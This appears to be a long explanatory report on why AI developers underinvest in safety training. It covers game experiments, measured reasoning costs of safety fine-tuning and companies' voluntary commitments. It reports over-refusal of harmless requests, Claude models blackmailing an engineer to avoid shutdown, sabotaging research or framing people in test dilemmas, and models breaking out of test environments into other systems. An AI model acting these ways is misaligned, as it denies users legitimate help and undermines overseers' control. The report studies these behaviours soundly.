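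The researchers' main check covered one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time and always found the right payoff for a single round. But it correctly updated the state of the race after a move only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. When the researchers replaced "Safe" and "Unsafe" with the letters P and Q, changing the story around the game shifted the model's play by up to 34 percentage points if P meant Safe, but not at all if Q meant Safe.

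Seven other models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, played the two-player race without undergoing the same check. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe moves ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people. Pham and colleagues break down the results by risk level for five of these models. The figures for people exclude the first round.

| Share of Unsafe moves | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
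|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

Claude Opus 5 reacted most sharply to risk, playing Unsafe almost always when the risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. People's choices hardly changed between 60% and 90% risk, but Fernández Domingos and Han's game-theory model of this race predicts, at its main setting, that Unsafe play falls from 98% to 2% over that range.

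A model can match the human average without behaving like people. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe 54% of the time, about as often as people did. But when Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each player's next move, the rival's last move accounted for 48% of the predictive weight for people and only 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. People also varied far more. The researchers sorted the opening five rounds into eleven common patterns and found all eleven among people, while all the Claude Opus 5 races fell into two of them.

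The best reason not to treat these agents as stand-ins for companies is that the prompt can easily change how they play. Adding a sentence that described the company's executive as very willing to take risks, instead of very cautious, raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. By contrast, people's measured attitudes to risk had almost no relation to their play. A simulated AI race with such agents may therefore just reproduce the attitude to risk written into the prompt.

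In races with three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, while GPT-5.4-nano chose it between 84% and 87% of the time. Adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompt, and each combination of model, group size and risk level had only ten races. These results therefore don't count against the theoretical result that more competitors usually make restraint harder.

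### Fines and conversation

Economists study free riding with the public-goods game. Each player gets some money and decides how much of it to put into a common fund. The experimenter multiplies the fund and divides it equally among all the players, including those who put in nothing. The original five-developer example was a public-goods game.

In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025), Alsobay, Rand and colleagues ran this game with 7,100 people, in groups of 2 to 20, under 360 sets of conditions. In half the conditions, players could pay to reduce another player's earnings. Players contributed an average of 73% of their money without this option, when a purely selfish player would contribute nothing, and 80% with it.

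Punishment, however, costs both sides money, and on average it left groups slightly poorer. In a second round of more precise tests, it lowered a group's efficiency (its earnings on a scale from no cooperation to full cooperation) by 44% under some conditions and raised it by 29% under others. The best predictor of the result was whether players could talk in a chat window, which mattered more than three times as much as any other feature. Longer games made punishment more useful only when players could talk.

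Alsobay and colleagues found that the cost and severity of a punishment hardly helped to predict whether it would bring a net benefit, though they acknowledge that their statistical model may have missed a real effect. In Han and colleagues' simulations of AI races, by contrast, the outcome depended heavily on how much a penalty slowed its target relative to the punisher. Alsobay and colleagues also asked 53 academics to predict the outcomes of new games, and the academics did no better than laypeople. This is a reason to distrust confident forecasts about how a particular penalty scheme would affect AI developers.

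### Pledges

Many experiments on pledges imitate climate negotiations, where countries also have no authority above them. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, gave each member of a six-person group $40. If the group did not pay enough into a common account over ten rounds to avert a catastrophe, each member would lose 90% of their remaining money. Players proposed a group target and made personal pledges, but neither was binding.

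When players knew that the threshold was $120, 90% of groups reached it, and contributions closely matched pledges. When the threshold could lie anywhere between $0 and $240, groups had an average chance of 42% of averting the catastrophe. Players in these groups pledged less than their group's target required and paid less than they had pledged. Some other groups learned halfway through that the threshold lay between $108 and $132. Their chance was 61%, but with ten groups in each condition, the improvement was not statistically significant. Only a fifth of them paid the $132 that would have guaranteed success, or $22 per player.

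An earlier experiment, *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), found that groups also cooperated well when they didn't know how much damage a catastrophe would do, provided they knew the threshold for preventing it. AI developers are closer to groups that don't know the threshold, because nobody can say how much safety training would be enough to prevent a disaster.

Pledges seem to help most when players start from unequal positions. Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues, in *Inequality, communication and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, found that inequality made groups less likely to reach a known target. Hurlstone and colleagues report that pledges greatly improved unequal groups' chances in that experiment, because richer players could signal that they would make up for what poorer ones couldn't pay. When players were equal, pledges made no difference to average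 contributions, according to the literature review in *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment* (Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim, 2025). By analogy, a large lab's pledge to bear more of the cost might help more than identical pledges from equal labs.

Publicly judging pledges has only a modest effect. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, had 195 students play a similar game in groups of five, and let some groups grade one another's conduct. Grading raised targets and pledges more clearly than it raised contributions. The largest gain in contributions, 19%, came when players knew they would be graded after making their final contributions, and it was only borderline significant. Players who pledged little almost always gave little, while those who pledged a lot only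 sometimes gave a lot.

Even automatic fines can fail to change behaviour if players write their own promises. In Del Ponte and colleagues' experiment, groups of three chose how much to produce. Each unit earned its producer 12 points but raised everyone's risk of a disaster that would wipe out their earnings for the round. Players proposed their own limits, voted on them, and decided individually whether to join the agreement. In some groups, members paid a fine of 8 points for every unit above their limit. Most players joined and kept their pledges, yet production didn't fall, because they had set lenient limits. If each AI developer chose its own training constraint, developers could likewise keep their promises without changing their behaviour.

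Agreements work better in the laboratory when they bind everybody to something demanding. Del Ponte and colleagues' review describes an experiment by Cherry and McEvoy in which contributions rose significantly under an agreement that took effect only if all players joined and that made anyone who broke it forfeit a deposit. Dannenberg tested an agreement that also required everyone to join but wasn't binding afterwards, and found no increase. In *Acceptance or rejection of welfare migration*, groups set a single compulsory contribution for all their members, and median contributions were almost always above 80%, compared with 50% at most in ordinary voluntary games. Much of that difference results from the rules of the game, since nobody could contribute less than the agreed amount.

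The software in these experiments recorded exactly what each player contributed, so it could enforce a rule or withhold a deposit without dispute. Developers who put down deposits to back a training constraint would first have to agree on an inspector and on what counted as a breach.

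## What safety training costs, as measured in experiments

Researchers can measure what a careful developer loses by testing a model before and after safety training, whereas in the laboratory games the experimenter set the loss. The training experiments bear more directly on training constraints than the games do because they concern training itself. However, most of them use small open-weight models and data that academics put together.

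### Measuring the tax

The measured tax is a model's reasoning score before safety training minus its score afterwards. A model that solves 60% of problems before and 52% after has paid a tax of 8 points. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, write this as

T = max(0, J(θ₀) − J(θ)),

where θ₀ stands for the model's weights before safety training, θ for its weights afterwards, and J for its average score on harmless reasoning tasks such as mathematics and programming. If the score rises, the tax is zero. The formula leaves out whatever the chosen tasks don't cover, including refused requests, staff time and delay. It also doesn't show whether the model became safer, so a tax figure means little without a safety score beside it.

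Most of the experiments use reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Training a model to reason tends to weaken the safeguards it already had. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that an ordinary model, Qwen-32B-instruct, gave harmful answers to 16.7% of harmful questions, while s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built from it, did so for 60.4%. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) switched the reasoning mode of Qwen3 models on and off without changing their weights. Reasoning raised the share of unsafe answers at all four model sizes, by 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points. Developers therefore often add a final round of safety training, and the tax is the reasoning ability the model loses in that round.

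### How learning to refuse can damage reasoning

Huang and colleagues gave an extra round of safety training to three reasoning models, each with 32 billion parameters, using two datasets of 1,000 harmful questions with safe answers. In the DirectRefusal dataset, every answer has the same one-sentence thought, that the model should not answer the question, followed by a refusal. In the SafeChain dataset, the answers include long reasoning about the request before the response. The team tested the models' reasoning on GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, and their safety on 1,000 harmful prompts not used in training.

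| Model | GPQA before | After DirectRefusal | After SafeChain | Harmful answers before | After DirectRefusal | After SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 58.6 | 35.4 | 51.5 | 60.4% | 0.8% | 30.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 55.6 | 40.4 | 54.6 | 50.7% | 6.3% | 42.1% |
| LIMO-32B | 49.5 | 34.9 | 41.4 | 29.5% | 1.2% | 30.5% |

DirectRefusal made all three models much safer but lowered their scores by between 15 and 23 points. The average score of s1.1-32B over three reasoning tests fell from 63.4 to 32.5. The ordinary model it came from scored 40.8, so the safety training more than erased the gains from reasoning training. SafeChain lowered the average score of s1.1-32B by only 7 points, but the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the prompts. LIMO-32B lost 8 points on GPQA with SafeChain and became no safer.

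Fine-tuning does this damage by adjusting the model's weights to make the words of each safe answer in the data more likely. Ordinary fine-tuning can adjust every weight, including those the model uses for mathematics. The safety examples contain no mathematics, so the training doesn't correct adjustments that make the model worse at it. Over five passes through the data, many small adjustments add up.

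The form of the examples probably matters as well. A reasoning model solves hard problems by writing pages of working, and DirectRefusal trains it on a thousand examples that stop after one sentence. If the model also starts to stop early on harmless questions, its scores will fall. Scores dropped less with SafeChain, which fits this explanation, although the two datasets differ in other ways.

Huang and colleagues used only fine-tuning on example answers, and they note that reinforcement learning, which big labs also use for safety, might give different results.

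### Making the training less destructive

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, argue that safety fine-tuning damages reasoning because it changes a model's weights too broadly. When they fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on refusals, the change to the weight matrices (tables of numbers) in most layers had a stable rank of about 40 to 100, meaning roughly that it ran in that many independent directions. Earlier research suggested that only one or a few directions control whether a model refuses. If so, the other changes would do nothing for safety and could disturb reasoning.

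Their remedy is an existing technique called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. The developer freezes the original matrix W and trains only a small addition to it:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA.

Here B is a matrix with r columns, A is a matrix with r rows, and α sets the size of the change. With r = 1, the change can run in only one direction. For a 5,000 by 5,000 matrix, the developer then trains 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million, which also reduces the computing needed.

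Xue and Mirzasoleiman tried this with DirectRefusal on models of 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Their graphs show safety about equal to that of full fine-tuning and reasoning close to the original, with slight losses for the 14-billion model in programming and the 8-billion model in competition mathematics. The 7-billion model improved. Setting r to 1 was enough. The method worked less well on models without reasoning training. Based on a mathematical analysis, they suggest this is because a narrow change does little harm to an ability spread over many dimensions, as they take reasoning to be, but more harm to a simpler one. They did not test jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

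*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* attributes the loss of reasoning ability after safety training to unfamiliar wording in the training examples. These examples usually come from another model or from people, so a model trained on them also learns someone else's way of writing. In the paper's method, the model being trained first puts each example's reasoning and answer into its own words. The method keeps the original wherever the rewrite rambles or comments on the task, then fine-tunes as usual. Fine-tuning on the original DirectRefusal dataset cut the average reasoning score of s1.1-7B from 57.8 to 18.5, while the rewritten data cut it only to 48.7. Average safety was 96.3% with the rewritten data, compared with 99.5% with the original data and 38.3% before any safety training. The remaining loss of 9 points is still large, and rewritten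 versions of two other datasets led to losses of 14 and 16 points.

SAVeR² goes further by putting reasoning tasks into the safety training itself. Sun and colleagues first fine-tune the model on 100 examples of careful refusals. They then use reinforcement learning on a mixture of harmful prompts and problems in mathematics, programming and other subjects, chosen to be neither too easy nor too hard for that model. For a harmful prompt, the reward is shaped from four parts:

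R = R_reasoning + α₁R_harmless + α₂R_consistent + α₃R_useful.

The four parts of the reward score the model on recognising the danger in its chain of thought, keeping harmful content out of both the reasoning and the answer, reaching an answer that agrees with the reasoning, and offering safe advice as well as refusing. Each part runs from 0 to 1, and the α weights are 1 by default, so a perfect response scores 4. A flat refusal with no advice would lose marks for usefulness, and a polite refusal would lose marks for harmlessness if it followed a chain of thought full of dangerous detail. Scoring the chain of thought conflicts with another training rule, that developers should keep it out of the reward.

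Sun and colleagues use the word "verifiable" loosely for these rewards. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* reserves it for rewards that a simple, fixed rule can calculate, such as a reward for a correct sum. In SAVeR², GPT-4o grades the safety rewards using written guidance for each prompt. People who checked its grades agreed with them 90% to 94% of the time.

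The method also edits each training step. Let g_s be the direction that would improve safety and g_r the direction that would improve reasoning. If the two conflict, meaning that their inner product g_s · g_r is negative, the algorithm replaces g_s with

g_s − (g_s · g_r / ‖g_r‖²) g_r.

Suppose a model had only two weights, and raising the second improved its reasoning, so that g_r = (0, 1). If the safety examples called for the step (3, −1), its inner product with g_r would be −1 and the corrected step would be (3, 0). This keeps the part of the change that improves safety and drops the part that hurts reasoning. Sun and colleagues prove that the correction prevents the loss in reasoning to a first approximation. Real training steps have finite size, so some loss can remain, and the correction protects only the abilities used in the chosen reasoning problems.

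The mathematics test MATH-500 allows a rough comparison. Xue and Mirzasoleiman did not use it.

| Training | Model | Before | After | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | s1.1-32B | 91.6 | 48.8 | 42.8 |
| SafeChain | s1.1-32B | 91.6 | 87.4 | 4.2 |
| DirectRefusal | s1.1-7B | 81.4 | 10.2 | 71.2 |
| DirectRefusal, rewritten by the model | s1.1-7B | 81.4 | 65.6 | 15.8 |
| SAVeR² | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 79.8 | 77.8 | 2.0 |
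| SAVeR² | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 92.8 | 93.1 | 0 |
| SAVeR² | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 94.0 | 93.2 | 0.8 |

SAVeR² lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's average score on five tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge by 0.7 points, and did not lower the other two models' averages. Average safety scores rose steeply, from 44 to 93 for the 7-billion-parameter model. But that model's score on LiveCodeBench, a set of 166 competition programming problems, fell from 39.8 to 33.7, which means it solved ten fewer problems.

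The method also had less damage to prevent than the table suggests. Ordinary reinforcement learning with a single safety reward lowered the same 7-billion-parameter model's scores by 3.8 points on average. Training on a dataset called STAR-1 lowered them by 4 points, but the same dataset lowered s1.1-7B's by 17 in the experiments on rewritten data. Those experiments used different tests and training settings, so no single figure for the loss applies to all models. DirectRefusal on a small model is close to the worst case, and a developer that chose its data and method with any care would probably lose much less.

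### Costs that reasoning tests miss

Safety training can teach a model to refuse harmless requests that look dangerous, which researchers call over-refusal. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model in Sun and colleagues' study refused 4.7% of harmless prompts on three tests designed to provoke this mistake. After training with SAVeR², it refused 47.7%. Adding harmless prompts to the training, with rewards for answering them, lowered this to 22.3% but made the model slightly less safe. The safety scores in the main results match those of the version that refused 47.7%, so the near-zero loss in reasoning ability may have been measured on that version.

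Better refusal examples in training may reduce false refusals. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) studied which parts of a refusal example lead to false refusals and found that changing those parts barely affected scores on general tests.

How often commercial models refuse harmless requests varies widely with the choice of prompts. According to Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, Claude Opus 4.1 refused 0.08% of harmless requests, compared with 0.05% for its predecessor, a difference well within the margin of error. It handled 98.8% of harmful requests safely, up from 97.3%. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety*, a commentary on a later model, gives a false refusal rate of 0.23%. But in *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of biology research prompts, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of the harmless ones. Mistral Large 3 refused 0.6% of all the prompts in the test, including harmful ones,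 and DeepSeek R1 refused none. The harmless set had only twelve prompts, each tried five times, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary use. Still, a biologist whose work resembled those prompts would have a strong reason to switch to a rival model.

Some of these refusals come from filters around the model rather than from training. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) measured the two separately, using harmless but suspicious-looking prompts. A filter blocked Claude Opus 5 on 17.4% of the prompts, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. Anthropic had described the same model's over-refusal rate as among the lowest of any recent model. Filters can also lower a model's measured ability. When the testing company Artificial Analysis tried Claude Fable 5, safeguards passed about 8% of the tasks to a weaker model, according to *Claude’s Benchmark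 Problems*. A developer that replaced a training constraint with a filter would therefore see similar losses, through blocked harmless requests and lower measured ability.

Safety training takes little computing, at least for small models. Huang and colleagues needed about 10 minutes on eight high-end chips for DirectRefusal and 15 minutes for SafeChain. Latif and colleagues made a 3-billion-parameter model safer with only 30 training prompts while largely preserving its mathematics score. In each round, their algorithm makes 30 slightly altered copies of the model and moves the weights towards the copies that behave best. This takes no more memory than running the model, but they have not shown that it is faster or cheaper overall than standard reinforcement learning. By contrast, Sun and colleagues used 1,024 chips for 500 training steps to apply SAVeR² to DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion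 parameters.

Staff time and delay are harder to measure. Huang and colleagues' analysis of overheads covers only training time and memory, but staff also have to write the data, try many versions and check the results, which may delay a launch. AI may take over part of this work. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes AI agents that design and run such training, and calls the results an early sign that this could soon be practical. Anthropic did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

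### Whether the benefit extends beyond the test

A developer that accepts these costs wants a model that behaves well in situations nobody tested. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) examined this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. They started from a known problem: in fictional dilemmas, Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved this way in 22% of trials.

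The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 dilemmas similar to those in the test, in which the AI behaved properly, but this only reduced the rate of bad behaviour to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with roughly three times as much data. Training so close to the test did not reduce bad behaviour in a separate, broader audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had received this sort of training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved far more often than later models in unfamiliar situations.

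Better results came from a dataset in which the AI gives thoughtful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma, so the AI never has to resist temptation itself. Three million tokens (fragments of words) of this advice worked as well on the dilemmas as about 85 million tokens of test-like examples, and the resulting model had the best overall score in the audit. The quality of the advice was essential, since the rate rose from about 1% to 19% when the researchers skipped the last step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles for the model. In another experiment, training on documents about those principles and stories about well-behaved AIs cut blackmail from 65% to 19%. The benefit of such documents also lasted through later reinforcement learning.

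OpenAI got a less encouraging result from a related method. For *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), its researchers trained a model on 230,000 public documents about AIs that make good choices, and then on reasoning tasks. The model did better on multiple-choice questions resembling the documents. On more realistic tests, it behaved no better overall than a model trained on documents about AIs that make bad choices. The training didn't affect general ability, but it had no clear benefit either. The two companies' studies don't contradict each other, because they used different documents and OpenAI deliberately left out the safety training that would normally follow. But they show that a method can succeed at one lab and fail at another. Kutasov and colleagues warn that their own results may depend on Anthropic's models and training systems.

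This uncertainty makes it harder to ask a rival to adopt a constraint. In the five-developer example, each developer that adopted lost 3 and gave every developer, itself included, a benefit of 1. If the constraint has only a 50% chance of working, that expected benefit falls to 0.5. When all five adopt, each gets 2.5 − 3 = −0.5 on average, so even a binding agreement would leave them worse off than doing nothing. An agreement is worthwhile only if the chance of success exceeds 60%. A rival can also reasonably ask for evidence from its own models, and a good score on a test that resembles the training data shouldn't persuade it.

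### Publishing a method instead of promising to use one

A cheaper method lowers the cost for every developer, and any developer whose cost falls below its own expected benefit gains by adopting the method even if no others do, as in the five-developer example. A pledge doesn't lower the cost, so if researchers can bring the cost close to zero, publishing their method may do more for adoption than a pledge would.

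There is some evidence that published methods spread. Huang and colleagues released their data, and Xue and Mirzasoleiman built on it within a year, as did the researchers who rewrote safety examples. OpenAI tested a dataset that outsiders had published. Anthropic has applied the techniques in *Teaching Claude Why* to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, after finding the fault in its own product, and says it hopes other labs will use them. These cases show researchers reusing each other's work and one lab adopting its own, but not a lab adopting a rival's safety method because it had little downside.

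The near-zero figures also come from a narrow range of models and training data. Sun and colleagues ran their full set of reasoning tests on models of up to 14 billion parameters. For the 671-billion-parameter model, they compare general knowledge scores, which fell from 86.6 to 85.3. Most of the safety data pairs harmful questions with refusals, but a lab also has to train agents that use tools and work for hours. Kutasov and colleagues traced Claude's misbehaviour to this gap in its earlier safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat.

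Small losses may also matter commercially. A lab that competes to have the best programming model might reject a method that lowers its score by one point, and it would certainly notice a loss like the one on LiveCodeBench. But the tests can't always detect small losses. With 500 problems and a score near 93%, chance alone can move the result by about a point. AIME, a competition mathematics test that several of these studies use, has only 30 problems, so one answer changes the score by 3.3 points.

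Better training methods can only remove a safety constraint's side effects. Low-rank training can preserve a model's math ability while it learns to refuse, but it can't win back customers who wanted the answers the model now withholds. It also can't restore the approval a developer loses by no longer using users' votes as a reward, so the collective-action problem remains for constraints like these.

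## How well companies have kept their public promises

When a training constraint stays costly even with the best methods, a developer needs another reason to adopt it. A public promise might provide one, because a company that breaks its word risks embarrassment and stricter laws. Companies have made many safety promises since 2023. Few of them concern training, but how well companies have kept them shows whether they put effort into safety when no law requires it.

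### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined them that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. All said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues took effect. Companies faced no penalty for breaking the commitments, and nobody was responsible for checking whether they kept them.

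Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, did the first comprehensive check of whether companies had kept these commitments. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' wording, and scored all 16 companies on each one. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 contained enough evidence that it had done what the indicator described. The team read blog posts, technical reports, safety policies and model cards (a developer's summary of a model's abilities and limits), and used an AI search service to find more. They excluded leaks, journalism and outside analysis. Two researchers separately scored each company on each indicator, 480 scores in all, and the whole team settled any disagreement.

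OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 indicators. Anthropic scored 80.0%, Google 76.7%, Microsoft 73.3%, and Amazon and Meta 66.7% each. The highest score among the remaining companies was IBM's 53.3%, and Apple, the last to sign, scored 13.3%. The published conference paper gives the average as 53.3% in its results section and 54% in its abstract, while the preprint by Wang and colleagues gives 52%. The preprint also has the average for each commitment, and the published version changed only some of the underlying scores.

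| Commitment | Indicators | Average score in the preprint |
|---|---|---|
| Attack one's own models to find dangers (red-teaming) | 3 | 35% |
| Share information about risks with companies and governments | 4 | 50% |
| Keep model weights secure | 3 | 17% |
| Reward outsiders who report faults | 2 | 34% |
| Label AI-generated sound and images | 4 | 92% |
| Report publicly on abilities, limits and risks | 7 | 64% |
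| Research the risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Help meet society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on the security of model weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators, and Amazon and Google each met one, for an average score of 17% (8 of 48 possible points). The published results section also lists an average of 22.9%, which is inconsistent with these scores.

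The score for labelling is high partly because companies that make no audio or image models got the points automatically. The eight companies that do make them still averaged 83.9%, higher than the average for any other commitment.

Companies did best on disclosures that also help them sell their products. All 16 described what their models can do, and every company except Apple listed uses to avoid. Only Anthropic disclosed a programme for detecting threats from its own staff. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had red-teamed for every type of risk named in the commitments. They were also the only companies that had agreed to share non-public information with the government, by giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

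The six highest scorers all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safe development of the most advanced models. They averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. Early signatories also did better, with the first seven companies averaging 69.0% and the next eight 44.6%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the commitments fit the ordinary business of the first seven better. These two groups of high scorers are nearly identical, because the forum's six members are the first seven signatories without Inflection, which scored 36.7%. The forum has published technical reports partly to help companies comply with voluntary commitments, which may have raised its members' scores. But several members are also among the world's largest companies and can afford more staff to test models and write up the results.

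### Thirty indicators and no training rule

None of the 30 indicators requires a company to train a model in any particular way. The red-teaming indicators concern attacks on a model that is already at least partly trained. Weight security protects the trained parameters from theft, and rewards encourage outsiders to report faults. The seven reporting indicators cover a model's capabilities, limitations, suitable and unsuitable uses, safety evaluations, and effects on society, as well as the attacks the company used to decide whether to release it. A company can report on all seven without describing its training data or the rewards it used in training.

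Three of the indicators on research into risks come closer: advancing safety research, advancing privacy and protecting children. A company could earn these points through a training constraint, such as removing personal details or images of abuse from its data, but it could also earn them without one. Meta earned the point for protecting children by partnering with Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. The fourth indicator in the group covers whether a company gives its trust and safety teams enough resources or authority. Only Google and Inflection earned that point, for building safety assessments into their launch preparations and letting these teams use a full range of tools against malicious users.

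A company could therefore have scored 100% without changing its training, or scored badly despite having very strict training rules. Of the eight commitments, weight security is the most similar to a training constraint, since both cost money, take place out of sight, and give customers little to notice. The low scores on weight security are discouraging, but companies have a legitimate reason to keep quiet about it, because a detailed account of their defences could help a thief. Still, some companies disclosed part of what they do, so complete silence was not the only safe choice.

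### Disclosure and conduct

Wang and colleagues gave a company zero for a commitment if they found no suitable document, whether the company had broken its promise or kept it without telling anyone. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. The researchers acknowledge that companies may have kept some of the others in private, so the scores measure what a member of the public could confirm.

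The scores can also be too generous, because the researchers relied on what companies published about themselves. They gave credit for a constructive step even when the company did something else that undermined it. Meta, for example, kept its point for protecting children even though the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there.

A company may score well on a commitment it has kept only weakly. One year after the first companies signed, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* quoted Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses labs' safety work for the website AI Lab Watch. He found that most companies technically met most of the commitments, but often weakly. OpenAI's programme for rewarding people who reported bugs excluded problems with its models, and those of Google, Microsoft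 and Meta excluded jailbreaks. Wang and colleagues still gave OpenAI both points for this commitment, but they looked at evidence from a further five months, and the programme may have improved by then.

OpenAI also earned all three points for red-teaming. Yet Transformer recounts a Washington Post report that the company rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o into one week and planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. A hurried test earns the same point as a thorough one on a yes-or-no indicator. Similarly, a developer could keep a promise to "do safety fine-tuning" with ten minutes of computing.

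The indicators were also hard to judge. The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 cases, or 76%, while two people assigning points at random at the average rate would agree on about half. Vague wording caused much of the disagreement, since the commitments don't define what counts as protecting children or how much red-teaming is enough. It is also unclear which models the promises covered. The July 2023 version applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, and the September version to models more powerful than the company's own best. Wang and colleagues scored each company's leading model at the end of 2024, but a weaker developer's leading model might not have been covered.

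The most serious gap is the lack of a comparison. All 16 companies had made the promises, so the scores can't show how a similar company would have behaved without making them. The researchers also didn't score the same companies before they signed. Their automated searches covered what each company had done since the start of 2023, about six months before the first signatures, so some of the points may be for things companies were already doing.

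### The Seoul commitments and other scorecards

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. Nine of them had already signed commitments at the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other seven were G42, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. The promises therefore also covered companies in Europe, the Middle East, South Korea and China, which matters because the collective-action problem involves developers in many countries.

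According to Wang and colleagues, the eight Seoul commitments aim to improve risk management, make companies accountable for safe development, and give outsiders enough transparency. The core requirement is a frontier safety framework, which must state the level of risk at which the company will act. This promise was more definite than most of those made to the White House, because anyone can see whether a company has published a framework, though not whether the company follows it.

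A framework can constrain training if a worrying test result leads the company to change its data or add safety fine-tuning. But the company chooses the remedy, and it might just as easily choose a delay or tighter access. It can also rewrite the framework, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause.

Other scorecards rate companies on criteria that don't come from the companies' promises. The annual Foundation Model Transparency Index has 100 indicators, including some on the data and computing a developer uses to build a model, so it covers training more directly than the White House scorecard does. But it scores openness, so a developer that admits to careless data selection can earn the same point as one that describes careful selection. Wang and colleagues report that such assessments almost always find large differences between companies, and that all of them are limited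 by how little outsiders can see of a company's internal practices.

One proposal is that future commitments should state a specific goal and the evidence that would show it has been met, fit each company's role, and require regular public reports. The first report would come six months after signing, partly to show whether a company has changed its behaviour. Anthropic already has a web page listing each of its commitments beside the actions it has taken. Such a page helps outsiders find the evidence, but the company still chooses what goes on it.

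### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which was by then part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. Amazon and Microsoft, which were among the first to sign the White House's voluntary AI commitments in 2023, did not sign the accord.

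The accord has four steps, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

1. Companies that train and deploy frontier models set up internal controls to monitor the models' capabilities and alignment, both during training and after release. These cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also ensure that their models don't hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways.
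2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to work out common standards. The language about hacking followed a series of accidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own.

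A company that breaks the accord faces no penalty under it. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcement. The text leaves open the possibility that the steps will later become law, but Trump opposed new legislation at the time. By contrast, the European Union's code of practice for AI developers is connected to a binding law. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) add in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking some of the steps in some form or had already promised to take them.

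None of the four steps requires a company to train its models in a particular way. The first covers training, which the 2023 commitments did not, but a company can monitor a training run closely without changing the data or the reward. The clause on hacking comes closest to a training rule because it requires a result. A developer could try to achieve that result by penalising break-ins during reinforcement learning, or by building a more secure test environment without changing the training.

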